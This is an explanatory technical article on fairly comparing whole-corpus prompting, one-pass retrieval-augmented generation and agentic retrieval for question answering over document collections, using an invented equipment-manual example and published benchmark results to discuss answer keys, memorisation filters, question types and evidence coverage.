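# Whole-Corpus Prompting, Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Agentic Retrieval: Comparing Them Fairly on the Same Questions

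## Three ways to answer questions from a document collection

Question answering over a document collection means answering questions from a given set of texts, such as a firm's contracts, a hospital's guidelines or a factory's machine manuals. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. A model can draw on what it learned in training and on its prompt, the text sent with the request. A company's internal documents were probably never in the training data, so the prompt has to include the pages that contain the answer.

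A language model can answer questions from a document collection in three main ways. In whole-corpus prompting, also called context-stuffing or long-context prompting, the prompt for each question includes every document. In one-pass retrieval, the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a single search picks a few passages and the model answers from those alone. In agentic retrieval, the model runs the searches itself, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers.

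An invented case shows how the three methods differ. A bottling company keeps 60 equipment manuals, about 1,500 pages in total. A technician asks how tight the pump's mounting bolts should be on the BW-300 bottle washer. The washer's manual lists the pump as a Kestrel P-40 but gives no torque for its mounting bolts. The P-40 manual, from a different manufacturer, gives the torque as 45 newton-metres but doesn't mention bottle washers. The answer therefore needs two facts from two documents, and the only link between them is the name P-40, which is not in the question. Researchers call such questions multi-hop.

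### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the 60 manuals come to 600,000 tokens.

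The context window is the most text a model can work with in one request. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything counts toward this limit, including the instructions, documents, earlier messages, search results and the model's answer. Anthropic's larger models take up to 1 million tokens, and a prompt that is too long returns an error. OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input may fill 922,000. The manuals therefore fit, but a hundred manuals of the same length would not.

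Vendors charge by the token. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, and that rate doubles for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Sending all 60 manuals with one question therefore costs $12 for input alone. If the vendor still has the processed manuals cached from an earlier request, reading them again costs $1.20, though storing them the first time costs $15. Cached text still takes up its full length in the context window. OpenAI chose to add the surcharge on long prompts, while Anthropic bills most of its million-token models at the same rate for any prompt length.

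Long prompts are slow and expensive to process. A model must process the whole prompt before it begins to answer, and in the attention step it compares each token with the tokens before it. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, cite this quadratic growth as one reason long-context models cost more to run.

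### Whole-corpus prompting

Here the software only converts each manual to plain text, joins the texts in a fixed order under their titles, appends the technician's question and makes one model call. The order is fixed because a cache can reuse only an opening stretch of prompt that stays identical from one request to the next. Putting the question first would therefore lose the caching discount.

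Whole-corpus prompting doesn't select passages, so no search step can discard the torque figure. But if the collection outgrows the context window, somebody has to cut manuals, and they may cut the pump's manual because it seems irrelevant to a question about bottle washers. If everything fits, the model has to find "Kestrel P-40" in one document and then find the right table in another, even though every other pump in the collection has its own mounting-bolt torque. Accuracy tends to fall as prompts grow, and the model can easily give a plausible number from the wrong pump.

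Before any of these methods runs, converting the documents to plain text can scramble a table or drop the labels from a drawing, and these losses can affect all three.

### One-pass retrieval

For one-pass retrieval, the software first cuts the manuals into chunks, which are passages of a set length, and builds an index of them. With 400-token chunks, the company would have 1,500 of them, about one per page. When the question comes in, the system scores the chunks for relevance and keeps the best.

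There are two common ways to score chunks. BM25, the usual keyword method, ranks a chunk higher the more often the question's words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the question and every chunk into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and ranks chunks by how closely their lists match the question's. Usually each list is a vector of length one, and the score is the dot product e(q)·e(p) of the vectors for the question q and the chunk p, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Keyword and embedding search often find different relevant documents, as Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) note in their overview of the field in *Is Grep All You Need?*, so many systems run both and merge the rankings.

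Some systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside each candidate chunk and re-sorts the list. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, applied one to the 20 most similar documents for each question. They use "naïve" RAG for the basic pipeline and "enhanced" RAG for one with extras such as reranking or automatic rewording of the question. Both are one-pass retrieval in the sense used here, because the sequence of steps is fixed in advance.

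The chunks that survive go into the prompt, and their number is called the top-k. A larger k includes more of what the model needs but also more irrelevant text, which can mislead it. Builders often use five. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for the Cessna 172 maintenance manual, uses five because page recall at k = 5 was already 93.37%. For the bottling company, five chunks make a prompt of a little over 2,000 tokens, which costs about two cents.

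For the torque question, the chunk that lists the washer's pump should rank near the top, since it shares "BW-300", "bottle washer" and "pump" with the question. The other four places could go to the washer's own bolt torques or to the mounting instructions of any pump the company owns. The P-40's chunk has no advantage over these, because the question does not contain "P-40", the only name that would distinguish it. If that chunk ranks sixth, the model doesn't receive it. Chunking can cause a similar failure if it separates the heading "P-40" from the row with the torque figure.

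Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, measured how often embedding search misses a passage needed to answer a question. The test searched 66,581 passages for 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark built on Wikipedia in which every question needs exactly two passages. For 2,359 questions, nearly a third, at least one of the two fell outside the top five. Dury then looked at 50 questions for which a different ranking method had recovered the missing passage. In most cases, embedding search had ranked the passage that resembled the question high and the other lower, sometimes at rank 49, 65 or 90. Retrieving twenty passages instead of five helped only in part, raising the share of needed passages found from 83.1% to 91.3%. Re-sorting the top hundred by BM25 added less than one point, which makes sense because BM25 also measures similarity to the question.

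Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* that, in multi-step questions, what to look up next depends on what has already been worked out. A single search at the start cannot use those intermediate results.

When the torque figure is missing, the model may decline to answer or give another pump's number. *SHREK* (2026) describes a retrieval system built on a graph of linked facts, and its failure analysis covers 42 refusals. In 32 of them, the system had found the first supporting passage but missed the next, typically because that passage shared few terms with the question. Refusals were a small part of the system's errors, so the proportion is weak evidence about its wrong answers.

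### Agentic retrieval

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The surrounding software, the harness, sends the model the question and a description of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) breaks the procedure into four choices: when to retrieve, how to word the next query, which evidence to keep, and when to stop.

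A good run on the torque question takes three model calls. The model searches for the pump in the BW-300, finds "Kestrel P-40", searches for the P-40's mounting-bolt torque, finds 45 newton-metres and answers. It rereads everything so far on each call, so if the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each search returns 2,000, it reads 1,000, 3,000 and then 5,000 tokens. The total is about 9,000 tokens, which costs nine cents without caching. This is far below the $12 for the full set of manuals but around four times the one-pass price. Ferrazzi and colleagues measured a similar gap, with their agent reading 3.3 times as many input tokens as their enhanced pipeline and taking 1.5 times as long.

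The tools come in three main forms. The most common is a search tool over the kind of index described above. The model writes the query, and the tool returns a top-k list. The builder decides how much of each result to show. In BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions over about 100,000 web documents, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had the tool return five results and only the first 512 tokens of each. They found that for 86.5% of the questions, at least one document still contained the answer after this cut. If a manual opened with a safety notice and gave its torques on page 30, the model would see the notice but not the torques.

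The second form has no index and gives the model ordinary file commands. The model can list every line that contains "P-40" with grep, locate files by name with find, and open the pages around a match with a read command. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this direct corpus interaction in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. They argue for it on the grounds that better reasoning cannot recover evidence that a top-k list has already filtered out. But grep only matches characters, so if the pump's manual prints the name as "P 40", a search for "P-40" returns nothing and the model has to think of the other spelling. A broad pattern such as "torque" returns hundreds of matches. Harnesses cap the output of each call, at 20,000 or 50,000 characters in most of the settings Li and colleagues tried, and this may cut off the relevant line. In long runs, some of their settings also blanked out older results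 to save room, so the model could lose a pump name it had found early before using it.

In the third form, the whole collection is stored as a variable in a running program. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes this design. At the start, the model gets only the question and some facts about the text, such as its length and a short excerpt from the beginning. It then writes code that searches the variable, cuts it into slices and calls a language model on each slice, and the program stores the replies in further variables. Printed output is again limited. The prompt reproduced in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) states that anything over about 20,000 characters gets cut, and advises passing slices to a sub-call rather than printing them. The torque question could fail if the model sends each manual to a separate call along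 with the technician's original words. The call that reads the P-40 manual would have the right figure but not the information that the washer uses a P-40, so it may well report that it found nothing. A second round of calls that names the P-40 would find the figure.

Whatever tools it has, an agent can also miss the figure through its own choices. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate passages that no query could have retrieved from passages the agent never searched for. They attribute the second kind to search drift, in which the agent fixes on the wrong intermediate name or drops a sub-question it has not yet answered. For example, an agent that misread the washer's parts list and took the pump for a P-60 would search for the wrong torque. On 1,000 multi-hop questions, their baseline agent gave 551 wrong answers, and in 382 of those it had failed to retrieve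 at least one required passage. When they added a running checklist of open sub-questions, without changing the search engine or the documents, the 382 fell to 234, so a good part of the missing evidence could have been retrieved.

However, total errors fell only from 551 to 533. The agent more often marked a sub-question as done before it had the evidence, or gave up. Some of that increase is an artefact of the method, because the checklist records premature conclusions that would leave no trace in the baseline. The test also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger one might make fewer of these errors. Even so, better search doesn't keep an agent from stopping before it finds the second fact.

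### Gold answers and gold evidence

To score any of these systems, a tester needs an answer key. The gold answer is the reply marked correct in the test set, here 45 newton-metres. The gold evidence is the set of passages marked as needed to reach that answer, here the line in the washer's manual that lists the P-40 and the line in the pump's manual that gives the torque. Wei and colleagues similarly define their gold passages as the minimal evidence a correct answer needs. With both the gold answer and the gold evidence, a tester can see whether an answer is wrong because the evidence never reached the model or because the model misread it.

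Test sets label documents differently, and the differences are easy to miss. In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues use "gold documents" for those that contain the final answer and "evidence documents" for all those that support a step towards it. The average question has 2.9 gold documents and 6.1 evidence documents. Under these definitions, the pump's manual would be gold and the washer's manual would not, so a system could score full marks for finding gold documents without finding out which pump the washer has.

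A labeled passage may also lack the needed fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports that this was true for 27.3% of reasoning steps, even though the system had retrieved the labeled passage. Searching again with a reranker raised accuracy by 25.3% on steps where the system had not retrieved the passage, but made almost no difference where the retrieved passage lacked the fact.

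A comparison of the three methods should test whether the way of supplying evidence changes the answers when all else is equal. Suppose the agent replies "45 newton-metres" and the one-pass system replies that it cannot find the figure. If both used the same model and could reach the same 60 manuals, and the pattern held over a few hundred questions, the likely cause is the extra search that the name P-40 made possible. If the agent also ran on a newer model, or the pump's manual was missing from the one-pass index, the company could not tell from these replies which method to buy.

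## The same questions and the same answer key

A comparison has identical ground truth when it meets three requirements. Every arm, meaning every system or condition in the test, gets the same questions in the same words. The tester marks every arm against the same gold answers. Each gold answer follows from the documents supplied, so that a careful person who read only those documents would reach that answer and no other. Where the documents don't settle a question, the gold answer is that they don't settle it.

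The torque question meets the third condition as long as both manuals are in the collection. But the pump's manufacturer might later raise the torque to 50 newton-metres in a bulletin the company never files, and an engineer who knows of it might write 50 in the answer key. A system that read the manuals perfectly would then answer 45 and be marked wrong.

### Questions the model can answer from memory

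A model that learned an answer in training can give it under any of the three methods, so that question doesn't help compare them. Suppose the model already knows the answers to a share m of the test questions and gets them right under every method. If two methods score a and b on the remaining questions, their overall scores differ by (1 − m)(a − b). When the model already knows half the answers, a ten-point gap on the remaining questions becomes a five-point gap overall.

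A model can realistically answer half the questions in a public benchmark without seeing the documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave GPT-5 questions from three public benchmarks with no documents. It correctly answered 50% of the HotpotQA sample, 63% of WikiHop and 75% of QASC. They also ran four retrieval systems on the HotpotQA sample, and all four scored between 83.8% and 86.5%. When they replaced the names in the questions and documents with invented ones, the scores ranged from 29.7% to 47.3%. The sample had only 74 questions, so the gap between the best and worst systems was two questions with the original names and thirteen with the invented ones.

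The usual remedy is a closed-book filter, in which the model answers each question without documents and the questions it gets right are dropped. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, applied one to 12 existing datasets containing 19,188 questions. Each question came with its own text, which ranged from an exam passage to a novel. They had GPT-4o answer without the text and dropped every question where its answer exactly matched the gold answer. This removed 5,560 questions, or 29%, and left 13,628.

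They then compared whole-corpus prompting with one-pass retrieval from the same text, using the same model for both. To find a strong retriever, they first tested several on a smaller filtered sample of 1,564 questions. Ordinary embedding search produced correct answers to 21.6% of these questions, and RAPTOR produced correct answers to 38.5%, so they used RAPTOR for the main comparison. RAPTOR groups related chunks, summarizes each group, and searches the chunks and summaries together.

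| Dataset | Text supplied | Questions | Kept after filter | Whole text correct | Retrieval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera | course material | 172 | 31% | 48.1% | 37.0% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 1,109 | 34% | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| NovelQA | novels | 2,283 | 38% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia | 2,300 | 45% | 57.3% | 41.6% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 2,200 | 51% | 78.7% | 65.0% |
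| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 2,200 | 76% | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| MultiFieldQA | papers, reports | 150 | 81% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| NarrativeQA | books, films | 2,211 | 85% | 29.7% | 21.5% |
| QASPER | research papers | 2,718 | 98% | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| QuALITY | stories | 2,725 | 100% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| TOEFL-QA | English exams | 962 | 100% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| MultiDoc2Dial | dialogues | 158 | 100% | 8.9% | 24.1% |
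| All | | 19,188 | 71% | 56.3% | 49.0% |

Whole-corpus prompting answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and retrieval answered 49.0%. Only whole-corpus prompting was right on 2,287 questions, and only retrieval was right on 1,294. Whole-corpus prompting led by 12.5 percentage points on the four Wikipedia datasets and by 5.0 on the rest. Li, Cao and colleagues warn that the Wikipedia figure may be unfair to retrieval, because the long texts in those datasets are relevant passages padded with distracting ones, and splitting them again for retrieval can break up text that belongs together.

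Oddly, the filter removed no questions from QuALITY or TOEFL-QA. Both are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a model that guessed blindly would get about a quarter right, and the filter should have removed about 900 of their questions. Coursera and NovelQA are also multiple-choice, and they lost more than 60% of theirs. The filter probably ran differently on QuALITY and TOEFL-QA, or not at all. This makes little difference to the comparison. Without those two datasets, the scores fall to 45.2% and 37.7%, and the gap widens only from 7.3 points to 7.5.

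Exact matching also misses questions that a model can already answer without documents. On MultiDoc2Dial, where the gold answers are long, GPT-4o matched the key on only 14 of 158 questions even when given the full text, so a filter that strict would catch very few of them. The wording of the closed-book prompt also matters a lot. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model with no documents got nothing right on any benchmark when the prompt did not push it to guess, but reached 67% on a set of HotpotQA questions when it did. And a filter fits only the model used to run it. On the HotpotQA questions that Liu and colleagues sampled, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% correctly without documents and GPT-5 answered 50%, so a test filtered with Gemini would still contain many questions that GPT-5 can answer unaided.

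Even a perfect filter would leave partial knowledge in place, because it drops only questions the model can answer in full without the documents. One question in the error analysis by Li, Cao and colleagues asks for the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country in whose government Anthony Ukpo served. Without the documents, a model may be able to identify him as a Nigerian minister but not give the ratio. The question then passes the filter as a two-step problem, although the model needs the documents for only one step. This partial knowledge helps some methods more than others, since an agent can add "Nigeria" to its query and one-pass retrieval can't. In the recorded case, the retrieval system identified the country as Nigeria but reported that its passages didn't give the ratio.

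The filter also keeps questions for which the model has memorized a wrong or outdated answer. These test whether the model relies on the documents over its memory, which is useful to measure but is a different skill from finding the right page.

Replacing names, as Liu and colleagues did, removes more of the memory effect but can damage the questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the *LaRA* benchmark to compare whole-corpus prompting with retrieval, found that some questions in an earlier test set with replaced names mentioned names that no longer appeared in the text. The renamed HotpotQA questions may have a similar fault. Given only the gold evidence, GPT-5 answered 83.8% of the original questions correctly but only 43.2% of the renamed versions. Part of that drop occurs because the model can no longer answer from memory, but with the right passages in its prompt, it shouldn't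 fail on more than half the questions unless some of them no longer make sense or the marking is too strict.

It is safest to keep every question, add a closed-book arm in which the same model is urged to guess, and report the results both with and without the questions the model answered correctly in that arm.

### Gold answers that rest on outside material

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whole-corpus and one-pass systems 162 questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. In some cases a system replied that the documents did not settle the question, which the researchers considered appropriate. The LLM judge (the language model that marked the answers) still counted the reply wrong, because the gold answer assumed information that the documents did not contain.

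This may have happened because Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) wrote the questions for a larger collection. The system in their paper, *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, held the machine manuals together with US workplace-safety regulations and alerts. They based each gold answer on the manuals or on regulatory guidelines, and had safety professionals and researchers review it. For the later comparison, Hamilton and colleagues cut the collection to the three manuals so that it would fit in the context window, which removed the source of any answer that came from a regulation. The expert review could not have caught this, because the reviewers had confirmed that the answers were correct, not that the three manuals contained them. Another possible cause is that drawings were lost in the conversion to plain text. One question is about the robot's external connection ports, which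 a manual may show only in a diagram.

The two papers also differ in the number of test questions for the milling machine. Singh and colleagues list 42, and Hamilton and colleagues list 51. Either one count is wrong or the set changed between the papers, so the shared benchmark alone doesn't justify comparing their scores.

Hamilton and colleagues argue that the faulty gold answers affect all the systems equally. All the systems lacked the same material, but they may have reacted to the gap differently. Suppose ten of the 162 questions have this fault, and one system declines all ten while another guesses from general safety knowledge and gets six right. The guesser gains 3.7 points, about half of whole-corpus prompting's 7.7-point lead over the better retrieval system. The paper gives no count of the affected questions and no breakdown by system, so the true effect could be much smaller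 or in the opposite direction.

A tester can prevent this by finding the gold evidence for each question in the text exactly as the systems will receive it. If the evidence isn't there, the tester should drop the question or change its gold answer to "not stated in the documents". Anyone who later removes documents from the collection has to repeat the check.

### Who wrote the questions, and from what

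Writing questions by hand is expensive, so test builders often show a language model one document or passage and have it write a question and answer. Questions made this way suit search because one passage is enough to answer each of them, and their wording tends to echo that passage, which helps both keyword and embedding search.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared generated questions with human ones on four document collections, using about 100 of each per collection. The retrieval systems scored consistently higher on the generated questions. There, the top-ranked passage was often all the model needed. On most of the human sets, a system that received only one passage did clearly worse than systems that received more. The generated questions still ranked different retrieval settings in roughly the same order as the human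 questions did. But when van Elburg and colleagues kept retrieval fixed and swapped the language model, the two kinds of question often ranked the models differently, and on some measures the order reversed. A company could therefore use generated questions to choose its top-k and still pick the wrong model with them.

Real users also ask shorter and vaguer questions. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested an information system at a Warsaw university faculty with 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8, with examples as short as "Timetable?". The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A system that ignored the question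 and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' set, so the search engine added very little there.

Those student figures cover only 165 questions. The other 157 (49%) had no single page that could answer them, because they depended on live data or personal circumstances, or were too ambiguous. A test generated from the documents contains no such questions, since every question starts from a page that answers it. Only 89 students at one faculty took part, and another organisation would get different numbers.

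Neither study included whole-corpus prompting. It has no search step that could fail on a vague question, so its scores would probably drop less than retrieval's when real questions replace generated ones. If so, a test that uses generated questions overstates how well retrieval compares with whole-corpus prompting.

Other questions put retrieval at a disadvantage. Suppose the bottling company owns thirty pump models, each with its own manual, and asks how many need a mounting torque above 40 newton-metres. The answer needs a figure from every manual, but a system with a top-k of five can deliver chunks from at most five of them, however well it ranks the chunks.

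*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from questions of this kind, such as how many companies took in more cash from financing than from operations. Such answers are hard to check by reading a million tokens, so Lu and colleagues computed the gold answers. Three language models extracted key figures from each document, and a value counted only if a clear majority of the extractions agreed. The figures went into a table, a model translated each question into a database query, and the database returned the answer. The paper describes the results as guaranteed to be correct, but this holds only if the translation is right, because a mistranslated query answers a different question.

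With about 128,000 tokens of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.2% of these questions correctly from the full text and 55.9% with retrieval. At a million tokens, the scores were 50.7% and 17.4%. Both methods got worse as the collection grew, and retrieval lost a larger share of its score. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an even lower result for retrieval on counting, ranking and finding the highest or lowest value across a collection. The best existing system it tested had an F1 score of 1.51. F1 measures overlap with the gold answer, normally on a scale of 0 to 100.

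### Why results have to be given by question type

If each method is better at some questions than others, the proportions in the test can decide the winner. Take a retrieval system that answers 90% of lookups and 30% of aggregation questions, and a whole-corpus system that answers 85% and 60%. If lookups make up a share p of the test, the overall scores are:

- retrieval: 90p + 30(1 − p)
- whole-corpus prompting: 85p + 60(1 − p)

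Retrieval wins by 84 to 82.5 when lookups make up 90% of the test, but loses by 60 to 72.5 when they make up half. The two systems tie when lookups make up 6/7 of it, or about 86%. Both systems stay the same throughout, so the result changes only because the test builder chose a different mix of questions.

The same thing can happen with measured scores. On LaRA's longer texts of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored higher with the full text than with retrieval on lookups (87.7% against 82.2%) and comparisons (64.7% against 40.8%), but lower on questions the text could not answer (56.3% against 67.3%). LaRA's overall scores, 72.0% for the full text and 65.2% for retrieval, are plain averages over four question types, so each type counts for a quarter of the score however often users ask it. In a test made up only of lookups and unanswerable questions, retrieval would score higher overall if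 more than a third of the questions were unanswerable.

A single overall score is therefore of little use to a reader whose own questions come in other proportions. Scores for each type let the reader apply their own mix. Five types cover most of what people ask of a document collection:

| Type | What a correct answer needs | Example from the bottling company |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | One passage that states the answer | What voltage does the BW-300 run on? |
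| Multi-fact | Two or more passages combined, often with one naming what to look for in the next | How tight should the mounting bolts on the BW-300's pump be? |
| Comparison | Matching facts about two or more items named or described in the question | Does the P-40 or the P-60 need the higher mounting torque? |
| Aggregation | A fact about every relevant item in the collection | How many of our pumps need more than 40 newton-metres? |
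| Unanswerable | Recognising that the collection does not contain the answer | What did the company pay for the BW-300? |

One way to tell an aggregation question from a comparison is to check whether one more pump manual could change the answer. "Which pump needs the highest torque?" is aggregation, though it sounds like a comparison, because the new manual might cover a pump that needs more. The new manual wouldn't change the answer to a question that compares only the P-40 and the P-60.

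A question's type depends on the collection as well as on the wording. If the company's maintenance plan listed every pump's torque in one short table, counting those above 40 would need only that passage and become a lookup. Testers should therefore assign types from the gold evidence. Li, Cao and colleagues instead sorted their questions by opening word, and found retrieval roughly level on "how" questions and ahead on a group of mostly yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no result is hard to interpret, because such a question may need one sentence from one manual or a figure from each of the thirty.

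## The same documents within reach

An arm's evidence pool is the set of documents it could read or search for a given question. A comparison is pool-matched when every arm has the same pool. It is still matched if one-pass retrieval reads five chunks and whole-corpus prompting reads all 1,500 pages, because choosing what to read is part of the method under test.

Suppose the bottling company wants a cheaper test of long prompts. For each question, a tester puts the manuals that contain the answer and three others in the prompt, while the one-pass system searches all 60. On the torque question, the long-prompt arm gets five manuals, including the washer's and the pump's. If this arm wins, the company learns that reading five well-chosen manuals beats searching 60. It can't use that method in practice, because nobody knows in advance which manuals contain the answer.

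### Collections that do not fit in the prompt

Testers often fail, without meaning to, to keep the same documents within reach of every method. The collection is longer than the context window, so they cut the text, sample it or read it in pieces.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) compared long prompts with one-pass retrieval on nine datasets, and long prompts scored higher on average with all three models. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo on multiple-choice questions about very long texts, where retrieval scored 43.7% and the long prompt 34.5%. The texts in the two longest datasets averaged 147,000 words, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's context window held only 16,000 tokens. The long prompt therefore contained less than a tenth of a typical text, while retrieval could search all of it.

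Truncation is easier to overlook when less of the text is missing. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) argued that retrieval can beat long prompts. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 score of 47.3 with retrieved chunks and 34.3 with a long prompt. But the texts averaged 150,374 words, or about 200,000 tokens, and Llama's long prompts averaged only 117,000 tokens, so roughly 40% of the text was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had room for all of it, scored 43.1. Llama had more text available with retrieval than in its long prompt, and comparing its retrieval score with Gemini's changes the model, so neither comparison shows whether retrieval beats reading the whole text.

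Cutting the corpus to fit the prompt is more likely to remove a needed document when a question needs several. If a random share s of the documents fits in the prompt and a question needs h of them, the chance that all h are included is about s^h. With half the manuals in the prompt, the one manual needed for a lookup is there half the time, but both manuals needed for the torque question are there only a quarter of the time. With a tenth of the manuals, both are there 1% of the time. Cao and colleagues used a random sample of the corpus for the full-context arm in their comparison with agents.

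Giving every method the same smaller sample keeps the document pools equal, but it also makes searching easier. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every relevant document in collections of up to 291,000. Two OpenAI models found 80% and 84.3% of the relevant documents in a 10% sample, but 48.4% and 53.1% in the full collections. Ordinary questions need far fewer documents, so scores on them would probably fall less as the collection grows.

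Search engines also lose accuracy at different rates as the collection grows. *FormBench* (2026) tested them on patents using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. As the number of distracting passages rose from about 23,000 to 749,000, OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.497 to 0.235, and a Qwen3 model trained further for the task fell from 0.746 to 0.512. A pool-matched result on 60 manuals may therefore not hold for 6,000.

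Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured the same effect by counting how many results a system must read. They hid facts in book text and ranked every line by its similarity to the question. The top 10 lines were enough to include both facts needed for every two-step question when the text was 10,000 characters long, but a million characters required the top 890.

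Reading in windows, where the software asks the model about each part of the collection and combines the replies, has the same weakness as an agent that sends each manual to a separate call, because the two facts needed may never appear in the same call. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, took a similar approach when they used a model to judge whether a text contains enough to answer a question. Because that model had a small window, they split the text into 1,600-token chunks and accepted it if any one chunk was enough. That rule would reject the two manuals for the torque question, since neither is enough alone.

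### Extracted text and page images

Two arms can receive the same files and still have different evidence. If the BW-300 manual named its pump only in a drawing, an arm given page images could find "P-40" there, but the name might be missing from the extracted text given to another arm.

Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniDoc-Bench* that image-based systems are often tested against unfair baselines that ignore everything except text. They gave text search, image search and a combination of the two the same pages, the same number of results and consistent prompts. They then measured how completely each system answered 1,600 questions, half of which needed an image. Text search scored 65.3%, image search 54.5% and the combination 68.4%, so on this evidence page images work better as an addition to text than as a replacement.

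The caption or a nearby sentence may answer a question written for a picture. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) therefore separates questions that a caption can answer from those that need the image, and checks the second group against the text the retriever can reach.

Text extraction alone can cause larger differences in accuracy than most comparisons of methods report. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the question-answering pipeline fixed and changed only the text extraction software. With perfect text, the pipeline answered every question correctly on all eleven document types. With text extracted from historical books, it answered between 8.6% and 83.5% of questions correctly, depending on the extraction model. Extraction accuracy did not reliably predict answer accuracy. On one document type, a model with 82.9% extraction accuracy led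 to only 53.0% correct answers, perhaps because its errors fell on words needed to answer the questions. A tester who isn't studying extraction should convert the documents once and give every method the same text.

### Coverage, reading and guessing

Coverage is the share of questions for which the model received the gold evidence, meaning the passages needed to answer. "Any" coverage counts a question if the model received at least one of those passages, and "all" coverage counts it only if the model received every one. If one-pass retrieval finds the washer's parts list but misses the pump's torque table, a torque question that needs both counts toward "any" coverage but not "all" coverage.

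Banerjee and colleagues tested retrieval on 2,255 questions from MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark in which each answer draws on two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks included at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. For the questions that the benchmark classes as inference, they included every gold fact 8% of the time.

Coverage should be measured on the final prompt, because a system can find a passage and then drop it. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. The share of questions with complete evidence in the prompt is the share for which search found everything, multiplied by the share of those for which the system kept everything. One agent in the study most often had complete evidence in its prompt after two or three searches. With further searches, that share fell by 10.9 points. The agent repeated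 similar queries, and the rule for merging results favoured passages that came up repeatedly, which pushed out needed passages found only once.

Counting retrieved gold passages can also overstate coverage, because a gold passage may lack the needed fact. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, this was nearly as common as failing to retrieve the gold passage.

Coverage makes it possible to split a system's accuracy into parts. Let c be "all" coverage, r the accuracy on questions where all the evidence reached the model, and g the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy A is then:

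A = c·r + (1 − c)·g

Suppose a retrieval system finds the needed evidence for 80% of questions (c = 0.80), answers 90% of those correctly (r = 0.90), and answers 20% of the rest correctly (g = 0.20). Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76. If the whole corpus fits in the prompt, whole-corpus prompting has c = 1, so its accuracy equals its own r, which must exceed 0.76 to beat retrieval. If the same model would answer 90% of all the questions correctly from the gold evidence alone, the long prompt can lower its accuracy by up to 14 points before it falls behind.

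Using "any" coverage in the formula by mistake greatly changes the predicted accuracy. With the MultiHop-RAG figures and the same r and g, the formula predicts 77% accuracy for c = 0.82 and 33% for c = 0.19.

The value of g is often higher than 0.20. Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were to questions the model could not answer without documents. A model may have learned the one missing fact in training, guess a yes-or-no answer, or find the fact in a passage not marked as gold. With g = 0.50, the retrieval system in the example would reach 0.82.

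Comparing r across arms can be misleading because each arm's r may cover different questions. Retrieval's r covers only the questions for which search succeeded, and these may be easier to answer, for instance because they need fewer facts or use the document's own words. The example below extends the one above to 100 questions. Whole-corpus prompting does slightly better than retrieval on the 80 questions where retrieval had all its evidence. But it answers only 84% of all 100 questions correctly, so comparing that figure with retrieval's r of 90% would wrongly suggest that the long prompt makes the model read worse.

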